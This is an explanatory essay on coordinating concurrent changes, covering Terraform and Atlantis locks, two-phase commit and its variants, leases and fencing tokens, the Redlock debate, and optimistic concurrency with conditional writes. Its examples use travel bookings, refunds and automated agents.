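Atlantis runs Terraform from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared files that colleagues review before merging. According to Atlantis' *Locking*, the tool locks the directory and workspace as soon as someone makes a plan, and keeps them locked until someone merges or closes the pull request or deletes the plan. The lock could last for days. Anyone else who tries to plan for the same directory and workspace gets an error with a link to the pull request that holds the lock. Other directories remain available.

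Atlantis has to hold this lock for so long because engineers apply changes before merging them. If a pull request creates a server, then between the apply and the merge the server exists but the main version of the files does not include it. A colleague who planned from the main version during that time could get a plan that deletes the server. The advantage of applying first is that if `apply` fails, the engineer can correct the files and try again in the same pull request, whereas a failure after merging would require a new one.

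### Removing someone else's lock

Because these locks are stored records, they can remain after the program that created them has crashed. Terraform therefore has a `force-unlock` command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command*, it removes the lock without changing any infrastructure. This is dangerous if the program that holds the lock is still working, because the command does not stop it.

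Suppose Maria starts an `apply` and her connection slows badly. Her colleague Tom finds the state locked, assumes her program has died, and removes the lock. He then starts his own `apply` while Maria's is still creating servers. HashiCorp warns that removing a lock this way can produce "multiple writers" and says that people should use the unlock command only on their own locks, when automatic unlocking has failed. The command requires the lock's unique ID, which ensures that Tom removes the intended lock but does not show whether Maria's program has stopped.

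Checking serial numbers on upload can also protect the record, but not the infrastructure. HashiCorp explains that HCP Terraform rejects an uploaded state unless its serial number is higher than the stored one. If Maria and Tom both start from version 41 and Tom uploads version 42 first, the service rejects Maria's version 42. But her program may already have created servers that the stored state does not list.

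HCP Terraform adds some precautions for its own runs. An ordinary cancellation lets Terraform record the changes it has already made and shut down safely. If that fails, an administrator can force the run to end, which stops the program as well as unlocking the workspace. According to HashiCorp's *Manage and view runs*, the button for this appears only after an ordinary cancellation has had time to work. Forcing a run to end can still lose part of the state and leave "orphaned resources", which exist in the cloud but which Terraform no longer tracks.

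Removing a lock is safer when its holder is only waiting for approval. In Atlantis, unlocking a project at that stage also discards its plan, so the engineer who made the plan must create a new one before applying anything. By contrast, `force-unlock` works without the kind of delay that approach locking imposes on a cancelled railway route.

### Changes the lock cannot stop

Terraform's lock is only a record that other copies of Terraform check for, whereas a railway lock physically holds the points. An engineer can still delete a server or open a firewall through the cloud provider's web console while the state is locked, because the console does not check Terraform's lock. The workspace locks in HCP Terraform and Atlantis have the same limitation.

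Automated systems can also make such changes. In an example from IBM, Terraform detects that the desired number of virtual processors in a batch-computing service has gone from 0 to 2. Such a service can adjust that number by itself when work arrives.

Terraform's check on saved plans does not catch these changes either. Suppose a plan made at five o'clock connects a server to an internal network, and a reviewer approves it because the network is closed to the public. At eight, an engineer uses the console to open that network to the internet. Terraform has not written a new version of the state, so the serial number is still 41. The check compares only the state's version, so the saved plan passes at nine the next morning, and Terraform may connect the server to a network that is now public.

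A new plan could reveal the change, since Terraform normally updates its information about the real resources before planning. IBM says that Terraform versions 0.15.4 to 1.1 reported all the outside changes they detected, while newer ones mention a change only if it directly relates to something the plan would modify. This spares reviewers a lot of harmless detail, but it could also hide a change that matters to them for a reason not written in the files.

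HCP Terraform lets a company run its own check after someone confirms the plan and before the changes begin. According to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*, the outside checking program has 10 minutes to respond, and a failed mandatory check stops the run. The program could query the cloud provider to check that the network is still closed, but only if someone had recorded that condition. A company could also remove its engineers' permission to make changes through the console while a plan is pending. The lock would then bind its own staff, but the cloud provider's automatic adjustments would continue.

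## Two-phase commit: holding several systems ready at once

A company's locks on its own refund records or servers cannot hold a seat on another company's aeroplane. When an action needs several systems, each must lock its own records, and a protocol must ensure that either all of them go ahead or none does. Two-phase commit is the standard protocol for this. It is separate from two-phase locking, which governs when a transaction may release its locks. *It's Time to Move on from Two Phase Commit* (2019) argues against two-phase commit but lists Oracle, IBM Db2, PostgreSQL, Spanner and Apache Kafka among the many systems that use it.

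### Booking a flight and a hotel together

Suppose a travel agency sells trips that need both a flight and a hotel room. The agency's booking program is the coordinator, and the airline's and hotel's databases are the participants. Assume for now that the airline and hotel let the program direct their databases, and that each database has already locked the seat or room the traveller wants.

1. The agency's program sends both databases a "prepare" message.
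2. Each database checks whether it can complete its booking. If it can, it writes the booking and a "yes" vote to disk, and then sends the vote. Otherwise it votes "no" and drops the booking.
3. If both votes are "yes", the agency's program writes "commit" to its own disk and sends that decision to both databases. If either vote is "no", or does not arrive in time, it sends "abort" instead.
4. Each database writes the outcome to disk, makes the booking final or drops it, releases its locks and sends an acknowledgement.

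Each party has to write its vote or decision to disk before sending it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list what must survive a crash: the "yes" vote, everything the voter needs to honour it, and the coordinator's decision. If the hotel's database sent its vote and crashed before writing it to disk, it would restart with no record of the booking. The hotel could then sell the room to somebody else while the agency committed the trip.

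The acknowledgements let the agency's program delete its record of the transaction. *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) notes that the acknowledgements are convenient for bookkeeping but do not make the basic protocol more resistant to failures.

Before voting, a participant can abort for any reason, such as a deadlock or a lost connection. By voting "yes", it gives up that right and promises to stay able to go ahead until the coordinator announces the outcome, so the hotel's database must keep the room locked. The wait is normally short. If a message takes 20 milliseconds each way and the coordinator needs 5 milliseconds to write its decision, the room stays locked for about 45 milliseconds after the vote.

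### When the coordinator fails after the votes

Suppose both databases vote "yes" and the agency's server then crashes. The hotel's database cannot safely commit, because it has no record of the airline's vote, which could have been "no". It cannot safely abort either, because the agency's program may have written "commit" to disk and told the airline to issue the ticket before the crash.

The hotel could ask the airline. If the airline has received the decision, the hotel can follow it. If the airline has not voted yet, it can vote "no" and both can abort. But if the airline has also voted "yes" and heard nothing, neither company can safely commit or abort, even though they can talk to each other. The agency may have already recorded a decision on its disk, and the traveller may already have a confirmation.

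Both databases therefore keep their locks until the agency's server comes back. If that takes four hours, the room stays locked about 320,000 times as long as usual. According to Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions*, an Oracle database in this position blocks reads as well as writes, because it cannot determine which version of the data is right. Other guests could not find out whether the room was free. As Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein point out in *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* (1983), the locks can also stop unrelated transactions. For example, a hotel that kept its number of free rooms in a single record might have to stop taking all bookings.

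### Adding a third phase

Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out when a protocol can avoid this kind of blocking. For every state a participant can be in, Skeen lists the states that the others could be in at the same moment. Participants that are still running never have to wait for a failed one if, and only if, the protocol meets two conditions:

- No participant can be in a state where, as far as it can tell, another may have committed or may have aborted.
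- No participant can commit while another still lacks proof that everybody voted "yes".

Two-phase commit breaks both. After the hotel's database votes "yes", the airline may have committed or aborted, and the hotel has no proof of how the airline voted.

Three-phase commit adds a step between the votes and the decision. When both votes are "yes", the agency's program sends a "prepare to commit" message, waits for both databases to acknowledge it, and only then sends "commit". If the agency's server fails, one of the remaining participants takes over as backup coordinator. If the backup has received "prepare to commit", everybody must have voted "yes", so it commits. If it hasn't, nobody can have committed yet, so it aborts. Before announcing its decision, the backup moves the other participants into its own state, so that if it fails too, its successor will reach the same decision.

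The extra step adds two messages for each participant. It also relies on Skeen's stated assumption that the network never fails and reliably reports when a participant has crashed. Suppose the hotel's database receives "prepare to commit", and the connection to the airline then breaks before the airline receives the same message. If each side treats the other as crashed, the hotel commits the room and the airline releases the seat.

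A cleverer protocol would not solve this, because Skeen and Stonebraker proved that no protocol can let both sides finish safely whenever the network splits and loses messages. Suppose one could. If the network split at the start of the booking, both databases would abort, and if it split at the very end, both would commit. Only one database changes its state at each step, so there must be a first step after which one would commit on its own while the other would still abort. If the network split then, only half of the trip would be booked.

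If the network splits, at most one group of participants can continue while the rest wait. With only two participants, Skeen and Stonebraker call anything more elaborate than two-phase commit "senseless" unless both can usually tell whether the other has crashed or the connection has failed.

### Replacing the single coordinator

Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, instead spread the coordinator's record over several machines. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, uses Paxos, which lets a group of machines agree on a value even if some fail. It needs 2*F* + 1 machines to survive *F* failures, so three machines can survive one failure and five can survive two.

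In the trip example, each database sends its vote to the agency's machines. A vote counts once a majority of them have written it to disk, and the trip goes ahead only if the recorded votes are all "yes". One machine acts as leader and announces the outcome. If it fails, another takes over and reads the records of a majority of the machines. Any two majorities of three machines share at least one machine, so the new leader cannot miss a vote that already counts. If the hotel's vote may not have been recorded by a majority, the new leader can try to record an abort on the hotel's behalf, which ends the wait.

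Two machines may both act as leader for a while, perhaps because one was slow and had not actually failed. This can delay the outcome but cannot produce conflicting outcomes. Gray and Lamport criticise earlier nonblocking protocols on this point, saying that a classic textbook does not explain what a participant should do when two machines both claim to be the coordinator.

Paxos Commit adds modest overhead. With five participants, and with the coordinating machines also serving as participants, it uses 17 messages to protect against one failure, while two-phase commit uses 12. The outcome arrives one message delay later, and the delay from writing to disk is the same. Two-phase commit is the special case of Paxos Commit that tolerates no failures (*F* = 0) and has only one coordinating machine.

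Paxos Commit does not depend on a single coordinator, but one participant that fails before voting can still cause the transaction to abort. A participant that has voted "yes" keeps its locks until it learns the outcome. If the hotel loses its connection to the agency's machines, those machines can decide without delay, but the hotel must keep the room locked until the connection returns.

### Forcing an outcome by hand

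Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that some applications cannot wait indefinitely for the coordinator to return, so participants that have already prepared may commit or roll back (undo their part) on their own. This is called a heuristic decision, though it is often a guess. The participant must record its choice in case the coordinator later sends the real outcome.

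Suppose the agency's server goes down at eight in the evening. At ten, the hotel's administrator has a guest at reception and a room that nobody can sell, so the administrator rolls back the booking and rents the room to the guest. The agency's server restarts at midnight, finds a decision to commit on its disk and completes the flight booking. The traveller now has a flight but no hotel room. If the disk had held no such decision, the server would have aborted the trip and the administrator's guess would have been right.

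HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* describes the same sequence between database servers, which leaves the data inconsistent. According to IBM's *Results of a heuristic rollback*, the server that rolled back returns an error to the coordinator when it is told to commit. The coordinator then waits for all the other participants to report before it determines whether the databases agree. The application has not yet received the error, so the traveller might not hear about the missing room for some time.

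Red Hat's *About Heuristic Outcomes* says that people usually have to sort out the results, and tells programmers not to write code that relies on such decisions. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* advises operators to step in only in cases such as when the transaction locks data that others need or when nobody can repair the fault soon enough. The hotel's administrator would have met Oracle's conditions for stepping in but still guessed wrong.

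### Prepared transactions that nobody closes

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, lets an outside coordinator prepare a transaction with one command and finish it with another. Once prepared, the transaction can only be committed or rolled back. According to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions*, a transaction should normally stay prepared only very briefly, but an outage elsewhere can keep it prepared for longer.

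A prepared transaction remains open after the program that created it exits. If it is still open at the database's next checkpoint, PostgreSQL saves it in a file, and it restores the transaction after a restart. A binding vote requires this persistence, but it also means that restarting the server does not release the locks. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, explains that if the coordinator never closes the transaction, an administrator has to find it and commit or roll it back by hand.

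Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page, warns that, besides holding locks, transactions left prepared for a long time interfere with VACUUM, the routine that reclaims storage from old versions of rows, and in extreme cases could cause the database to shut down. PostgreSQL numbers its transactions with a counter that eventually starts again, and it must retire old numbers before it can safely reuse them. The counter allows for about two billion transactions at a time. If one forgotten transaction kept a server from retiring any numbers, and the server used 1,000 a second, it would run out in about three and a half weeks.

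People can create these transactions without realising it. In a discussion among PostgreSQL developers, *Prepared transactions vs novice DBAs, again*, Heikki Linnakangas describes a case where the command apparently came from the software connecting a Java program to the database. The program's developers very likely didn't know they were using two-phase commit. Linnakangas thought that only turning the feature off by default would prevent such cases. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* now advises keeping the feature disabled unless a transaction manager is in place to close prepared transactions promptly.

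### Helland's objection and Spanner's reply

Pat Helland spent much of a career promoting transactions that span several machines, then turned against them. In *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007), Helland gives the opinion, based on experience, that developers of large applications generally do not use them, and that projects that try them fail because the transactions are slow and fragile. In a later interview with the programming podcast CoRecursive, Helland said that the approach works "pretty well for a handful of computers that are close together" but becomes difficult at the scale of large web services.

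It is easy to calculate part of the fragility. Suppose the agency, the airline and the hotel each have a system that works 99.9% of the time, and that their failures are independent. All three are working

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7%

of the time. A single system is down for nearly 9 hours a year, but the trip service is unavailable for about 26. With ten such systems the figure falls to 99.0%, or more than 87 hours a year. Most of these failures would simply prevent a booking or abort it. The ones that come between the votes and the decision are worse, because the healthy databases then have to keep their locks. Skeen and Stonebraker make the same point: blocking can limit the availability of data at a reliable site to that of the weakest part of the system.

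In *Spanner*, Corbett, Dean and colleagues at Google (2013) cite Helland's paper as an example of the view that two-phase commit has too much overhead. They reply that programmers should deal with slow transactions when they become a problem, rather than always work around the lack of transactions. According to a University of Washington lecture on Spanner, Jeff Dean considered the lack of distributed transactions the biggest mistake in the design of an earlier Google database. Users needed such transactions and built their own, often incorrectly.

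Spanner keeps each portion of its data on a group of machines that use Paxos to agree on every change. When a transaction involves several groups, their leaders run two-phase commit, with one group as coordinator and the others as participants. The coordinator group stores its record across all its machines, so another machine can take over if the leader fails. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) says that two-phase commit between such resilient groups is often preferable to three-phase commit.

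If a coordinator runs on three machines, each working 99.9% of the time, and needs any two of them, the same arithmetic puts its availability at about 99.9997%. Replication therefore cuts its downtime from nearly nine hours a year to about a minute and a half. But if the airline and the hotel each still depend on one machine, the availability of the whole trip service only improves from 99.7% to 99.8%. If all three parties replicate their systems, the service's expected downtime falls to about five minutes a year. Downtime would be much higher if a software fault stopped every copy at once.

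Spanner's approach therefore works best when one organisation controls all the participants, as Google does. Even there, Corbett and colleagues say that most transactions involve a single group and do not need two-phase commit. Replication also does not help with transactions that are slow for other reasons. High Scalability's *Spanner* notes that long and large updates still lock and block, so programmers still have to keep transactions short.

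### A participant who votes the next morning

Suppose an employee's travel agent is a program. It finds a flight and a room at five in the afternoon, but a manager has to approve the cost. The manager's approval resembles a third participant's vote, since the trip should go ahead only if everybody says yes.

If the agent asks for all three votes at once, the two databases answer within milliseconds, but the manager doesn't answer until nine the next morning. The seat and the room stay locked for 16 hours. The coordinator can still abort until the manager answers, because it has not decided to commit. The databases can no longer abort on their own, so they depend on the coordinator all night. If the coordinator's server fails once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of a failure is about 1 in 80 million during the usual 45 milliseconds, but about 1 in 60 during 16 hours.

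Paxos Commit would let another machine take over from the failed server. It could also record an abort for a manager who never answers, but it could not get a "yes" from a manager any sooner.

The agent could instead wait for the manager's approval before asking the databases to prepare. The locks would again last only milliseconds, but nothing would hold the seat or the room overnight. If somebody had bought the seat by morning, the airline's database would vote "no" and the trip would not go ahead. The prepare step would then work as a re-check, though it would miss a higher fare unless the approved price was one of its conditions.

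Either arrangement requires the airline and the hotel to offer a prepare step. PostgreSQL's version follows the model of X/Open XA, a standard for connecting databases to an outside transaction manager. A prepare step is useful when one company runs both the databases and the coordinator. An outside business has much less reason to offer one, since a customer's crashed program could lock the business's stock for hours. Many ordinary services also have nothing to prepare. An email, for instance, is on its way as soon as a program sends it.

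The nearest equivalent is a temporary hold. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of ways to connect business systems, describes one called Try-Confirm-Cancel. The provider accepts a request provisionally and completes it only when the customer confirms. It drops the request if the customer cancels or, usually, if a time limit runs out. A hotel can hold a room this way, and card payments work similarly when a bank reserves an amount that the merchant collects later.

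The time limit protects the hotel from a customer who disappears, but it also weakens the promise. Suppose the airline and the hotel both hold their bookings until nine o'clock, and the manager approves the trip ten seconds before then. The agent confirms the flight with two seconds left, but its message reaches the hotel one second after nine, when the room has already been released. Both companies have followed their rules, but the traveller has a flight and no room. The agent now has to find another hotel or, if the fare allows it, cancel the flight.

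## Locks that expire and holders that are late

A hotel that holds a room until nine o'clock can release it then without knowing whether the customer's program has crashed. But if the shop's refund agent locks an order without a time limit and its server then loses power, nobody else can help the customer until someone repairs the server or risks removing the lock by hand.

A lease is a lock that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it, so a holder that crashes blocks others only until the lease expires. But the lease can also expire while its holder is still working.

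### How long a lease should last

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. During a lease, the server doesn't allow anyone to change the file without the holder's approval. With a 10-second lease, a computer can use its copy again after 5 seconds without contacting the server, but after 10 seconds it has to check with the server first. If someone tries to install a new version while a holder is unreachable, the server waits for that holder's lease to expire before installing it.

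A short lease reduces this waiting but needs more renewals. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a computer read files 0.864 times a second on average. Ignoring message delays, each request for a 10-second lease therefore covers

1 + 0.864 × 10 ≈ 9.6 reads,

so the checking traffic falls to about a tenth of what it would be if the computer asked before every read. A one-minute lease would cut it to about 2%. But checking made up only 30% of the server's traffic to begin with, so the longer lease would reduce the total by less than 4%, and a crash could hold up a change for six times as long. Gray and Cheriton concluded that about 10 seconds was a good choice for their system.

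A computer that only reads files loses little when its lease expires, because it can request another. If a program's lease expires in the middle of a long job, another program may take over the job, so the first has to keep renewing. Google's lock service, Chubby, works this way. A program may hold a lock for hours or days, but Chubby normally extends its lease by only 12 seconds at a time (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). An agent holding a lock while it waits for a manager from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. would need about 4,800 extensions.

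A lease holder that is working normally can still miss a renewal. *LeaseGuard* (2026) tested a program that decides whether an AI agent may carry out a destructive operation on a resource another agent is using. When the agent using the resource missed a renewal, the program allowed the operation as soon as the lease expired, even though that agent was still running.

Leases also depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, it may give the lease to another holder while the first still has time left by its own clock. Trencséni (2026) calculates the necessary margin in *PaxosLease Revisited*. If every clock may run up to 1% fast or slow and the holder stops after 10 seconds by its own clock, the machines that granted the lease must not grant it to another holder for at least 10 × 1.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 10.2 seconds by their clocks.

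Such rules are easy to get wrong. Trencséni checked PaxosLease, a 2012 protocol, with software that works through the possible sequences of events, and found sequences in which two machines held the same lease. In one, the only fault was that a granting machine restarted around the time of a renewal.

### When thousands of leases expire together

The system that renews the leases can fail too. In Amazon's October 2025 cloud outage, the faulty update that removed DynamoDB's internet addresses also stopped the renewal of leases in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, then needed another three to restore the leases.

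EC2's virtual servers run on physical machines. According to AWS, a management system holds a lease on each machine and has to check the machine's state every few minutes to keep it. EC2 starts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, and the failure unfolded as follows, in Pacific time:

- **11:48 p.m., 19 October:** The checks began to fail. Leases slowly expired until 2:24 a.m., though virtual servers that were already running carried on normally.
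- **2:25 a.m., 20 October:** DynamoDB was working again, and the management system began to re-establish the leases. There were so many machines that its attempts timed out before it could complete them, and the retries added more work to the queue.
- **4:14 a.m.:** After trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected servers in the management system, which emptied their queues.
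- **5:28 a.m.:** Every machine had a lease again.

A queue like this can stop making progress. Suppose the system can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after 5 minutes. If 2,000 requests are waiting, a new one will take 20 minutes to reach the front, 15 minutes after it expired. The system then spends its time on expired requests, and each failure adds another request to the queue. Limiting the work helped because with fewer than 500 requests waiting, every request would be handled in time.

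AWS had no established recovery procedure for this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". It is now building tests of the recovery process. Launches did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m., because the delay had also created a backlog of network settings. Three-hour leases would have outlasted the DynamoDB fault, but they could have left machines tied to a failed manager for up to three hours.

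### A pause that outlasts the lease

EC2's customers had to wait, but a lease can cause worse trouble when its holder is slow but still running. Suppose a shop keeps the day's total refunds in a shared file, and its till and website both add to that total. Each must take a 30-second lease before changing the file. The total is 400 pounds.

1. The till takes the lease and reads 400. It has a refund of 80 pounds to add.
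2. The till's program pauses for 40 seconds, and its lease expires.
3. The website takes a new lease, reads 400, adds a refund of 50 pounds and writes 450.
4. The till's program resumes and writes 480.

The total should be 530 pounds, but the website's refund has disappeared from it. Both programs took the lease before they touched the file, and the lock service never granted it to both at once.

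Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains why such pauses are hard to rule out. Many programs occasionally stop to reclaim unused memory. These stops are usually brief, but some have lasted several minutes, and the database HBase used to have this bug. The till could check the time just before writing, but its program could pause between the check and the write. Even without a pause, the message could arrive late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

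If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby can withhold the lock from everyone else for up to a minute. This precaution, called the lock-delay, resembles the wait that approach locking imposes on a cancelled railway route. Burrows calls it "imperfect", and GitHub's 90-second delay would have outlasted it. Engineers can calculate how long a train needs to stop, but they usually can't calculate the longest time a program might pause.

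### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases every time it grants the lease. The lease holder includes its token with each write. The file store records the highest token it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

Say the till gets token 33 and the website gets token 34. The website writes 450 with token 34. When the till tries to write 480 with token 33, the store rejects the write. The till then takes a new lease with token 35, reads 450 and writes 530, which is correct.

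Chubby already had something similar in 2006. A program holding a lock can ask for a "sequencer", which contains the lock's name, its type (shared or exclusive) and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The program sends the sequencer with its requests, and the receiving server should reject any request whose sequencer is no longer valid. The simplest version adds one number to each write request and one "if" statement to the file server. Burrows offers the lock-delay for servers that don't check sequencers.

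A reader asked Kleppmann why the tokens have to increase and could not be random. The store has no record of when the lock service granted each lease, so a write with a random token that is new to the store could come from the newest holder or from an old one that paused before its first write. An increasing number shows which holder got the lease later.

Another reader found a case where even increasing numbers do not prevent a lost write. Suppose the website also pauses, after reading 400 but before writing. The till resumes first and writes 480 with token 33, which the store accepts because it has not yet received token 34. The website then writes 450 with token 34, and the store accepts that too, erasing the till's refund. Kleppmann agreed that this looked risky and said it would be safe for some kinds of write but not others. In this example, the store could prevent the loss by recording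 token 34 when the website reads the file, then rejecting the till's write.

### The dispute over Redlock

Redis is a data store that many programmers also use for locks. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), designed Redlock so that a lock could survive the failure of a Redis server. As he explains in *The Redlock Algorithm*, a program asks five independent Redis servers for the lock, giving each the same random value and time limit. It gets the lock if at least three agree before the limit runs out. Its remaining working time is the limit minus the time spent getting the lock and a small allowance for clock errors. With a 30-second limit, 2 seconds spent getting the lock and a 1% allowance, the program has about 27.7 seconds left to work.

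Kleppmann's objection depends on what the lock is for. Some locks only save effort, and if one fails, a customer might get the same email twice. A single Redis server is good enough for those. Other locks prevent serious harm, such as a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. Kleppmann argues that Redlock is not safe enough for these because it provides no increasing token and relies on clocks. Suppose one program holds the lock on servers A, B and C, and the clock on C jumps forward, so C releases the lock early. Another program can then get the lock on C, D and E, and both programs now hold it on a majority of the five servers.

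antirez (2016) replied the next day. Administrators can prevent clocks from jumping, and Redlock only needs the servers to measure durations roughly, for example 5 seconds to within 10%. Sanfilippo did agree that Redis should switch to a type of clock that nobody can reset.

Kleppmann had also described a program that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way, and then wrongly believes it holds the lock. Sanfilippo pointed out that Redlock checks the time again after the replies arrive, so the program would notice the delay. Kleppmann admitted overlooking this check, but replied that a pause just after it would cause the same problem. Sanfilippo accepted that, and said it was true of every lock that expires.

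Their main disagreement is about tokens. Sanfilippo argues that you hardly need a strong lock if the store can refuse late writes. He sees locks as most useful for resources without that protection, such as another company's service or a system that moves physical objects. If the store supports conditional writes, he says, Redlock's random value is enough. A program stores its value next to the data, then reads the data, and the store accepts the program's change only if the value is still there.

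This would work for the refunds. The website would replace the till's value with its own, and the store would refuse the till's write of 480. It would work even if both programs paused, a case in which Kleppmann's simple rule fails. If the till paused before storing its value, it could later replace the website's value, but then the store would refuse the website's write, and the website could try again.

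But the protection here comes from the store's conditional write and would be just as strong if the lock failed completely. Sanfilippo is right that many resources cannot check writes this way. A lease makes collisions at those resources less frequent but cannot rule them out. *The Redlock Algorithm* now says both sides agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

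### Testing the locks in etcd

Kleppmann advised people who need correctness to use fencing tokens with a lock service built on a consensus protocol, such as Paxos. The service alone is not enough, as Jepsen, a company that tests distributed systems, found when it examined the version of etcd current in October 2019. Etcd is a store that uses a consensus protocol and also offers locks. In the test, five processes used an etcd lock to take turns adding numbers to a collection held outside etcd. Each read the collection, waited about a second and wrote it back with one more number. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the updates that would have appeared successful to users were lost.

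Jepsen chose these conditions to provoke failures, so 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A bug also added to the failures, because a process could lose its lease while queueing for the lock and still be told that it held it. The etcd developers fixed this bug. But leases of one to three seconds generally failed within minutes even when Jepsen caused no faults, and longer leases make such failures rarer but do not eliminate them.

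Jepsen also kept the collection inside etcd and made each write conditional on the lock still existing, which prevented the lost updates. etcd's developers accept that their lock safely keeps others out only for data inside etcd, and only if the program uses this kind of check. A lock whose holder can be late is therefore safe only if the resource makes its own check at the moment of writing.

That token check blocks the holder's late writes, but it does not complete work the holder left half done. If the till records a refund in one file and crashes before updating the total in another, somebody still has to correct the total.

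*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents. Once a lease expires, the scheduler may give the work to another agent, but the system that receives the writes has to check which agent currently owns the work.

Even then, the new owner cannot assume that the previous owner did nothing. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses numbers similar to fencing tokens to refuse late results, but never as evidence that an earlier action did not happen. Suppose an agent with token 33 sends 80 pounds through the bank just before its lease expires, and another agent takes over with token 34. The shop's database can refuse anything more from the first agent, but the bank never received either token and the money has already been sent. The new agent has to check with the bank about the earlier payment before it sends another.

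## Re-checking just before acting

If a store can reject an outdated write by itself, the programs that use it may not need to lock anything beforehand. Kung and Robinson's database method, optimistic concurrency control, relies on this. It is called optimistic because it assumes that conflicts are rare and that occasionally starting again is more efficient than making every program wait.

### Read, validate, write

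A transaction under this method has up to three phases. In the read phase, it reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. The database tracks which records the transaction reads (its read set) and which it changes (its write set). In the validation phase, the database compares the read set with the write sets of other transactions that have finished since this one began. If any record appears in both, the database discards the copies and restarts the transaction. Otherwise, in the write phase, the database replaces the originals with the copies.

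The database uses a counter to determine which transactions to compare. The counter goes up by one whenever a transaction successfully changes something. Suppose the counter is at 40 when a refund transaction begins by reading an order and the refund limit.

1. Transaction 41 corrects the spelling of a name in a customer record.
2. Transaction 42 lowers the limit from 100 pounds to 90.
3. The refund transaction finishes its work. The counter is now at 42, so the database checks the write sets of transactions 41 and 42.
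4. Transaction 41 changed nothing that the refund transaction had read, but transaction 42 changed the limit. The refund transaction starts again.

The second attempt reads a limit of 90 and commits the 80-pound refund as transaction 43. The first attempt would have been fine too, but the database checks only which records changed, not whether the refund is still allowed.

Validation and writing have to happen as a single step. Otherwise two transactions could each read the order as "not refunded", pass validation at the same moment and both record a refund. In the simplest version of the method, Kung and Robinson put both phases in a critical section, which is code that only one transaction can run at a time.

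The database can do some of the checking before it enters the critical section. If 1,000 transactions have finished since the refund transaction began, it can check those first. If 10 more finish during that check, only those 10 remain. The database could check them outside the critical section too, then look for any that finished in the meantime. However many early rounds Kung and Robinson add, these only shorten the final validation and write, which must still happen without interruption.

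They expected the step to be short anyway. Reading can mean waiting for a disk, while validation and writing usually happen in memory. The read phase should therefore last orders of magnitude longer in their main example, a large database index to which several transactions add entries at once. With 10,000 pages at the index's lowest level, the chance that one insertion forces another to restart is below 0.07%.

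The method works less well for long gaps. A database can store only a limited number of old write sets, and if it has discarded the ones it needs, validation fails. Suppose it processes 1,000 changes a second and keeps the latest million write sets, which cover about 17 minutes. A refund that waited 16 hours for a manager would fail validation even if nobody had changed the order or the limit.

Kung and Robinson handle starvation, where a transaction keeps failing validation, by restarting the transaction inside the critical section, so that no other transaction can write until it finishes. They acknowledge that this amounts to locking the whole database against changes. That may be tolerable when a transaction takes a few milliseconds, but an agent might need ten minutes to redo its work.

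### Conditional writes in everyday systems

Many systems offer the same protection for a single value or record through a conditional write. The smallest version is compare-and-swap, a processor instruction that replaces a value in memory only if it still matches an expected value. If two programs try to sell the last theatre ticket, both may read that one ticket is left and try to change 1 to 0. The processor makes the first change and reports that the second has failed, because the value is no longer 1.

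Web services can do this with HTTP, the protocol that browsers and programs use to communicate with servers. The server sends each record with an ETag, a label for its current version. To change the record, a program sends the label back in the `If-Match` field, and the server makes the change only if the label still matches. Otherwise it returns error 412, "Precondition Failed". According to Fielding's edition of the standard, this check is meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work.

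A server can also require a condition and return error 428 if a program leaves it out. Jurkovikj (2026), in *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, proposes making this compulsory for records that people and automated programs both edit. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing. It requires the comparison and the change to be one step for everything that can alter the record, including background jobs, data migrations and administrators' tools. Otherwise, a nightly clean-up job that writes straight to the database could alter the record between the comparison and the change, much as an engineer at a web console can bypass Terraform's lock.

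Jurkovikj also requires a program to send the label of the version it based its change on. The program does not need to fetch a new label just before writing, and doing so carelessly can defeat the check. Suppose an agent decides on a refund after reading version 17 of an order, and a colleague's refund then creates version 18. The server rejects the agent's write if it carries label 17. But if the agent fetches label 18 and attaches it to the old decision without rereading the order, the server accepts the write and the customer gets two refunds.

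Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, gives every object it manages a `resourceVersion`, which currently comes from etcd, the store whose locks Jepsen tested. Kubernetes' *api conventions* give the example of two programs that read the same object, change different fields and write the whole object back. The later write would erase the earlier program's change, but if it includes the version, it fails with error 409, "Conflict". Its program should then reread the object, redo its change on the new copy and resubmit.

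Kubernetes' documentation warns that a program may have trouble updating an object that others keep changing, even if they change only fields it does not want to edit. The program can avoid this by sending a patch, which contains only its own changes, together with a test of a particular value. For example, it could raise a counter from 5 to 6 only if the counter is still 5, regardless of other changes to the object. This lets a program test a safety condition instead of a version, which, as Zheng and colleagues point out, also changes when the object is changed in harmless ways.

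Each of these updates covers only one object, because Kubernetes does not support transactions over several. If a shop kept its orders and its refund limit as two Kubernetes objects, an agent could make its update conditional on the order but not also on the limit in the same request.

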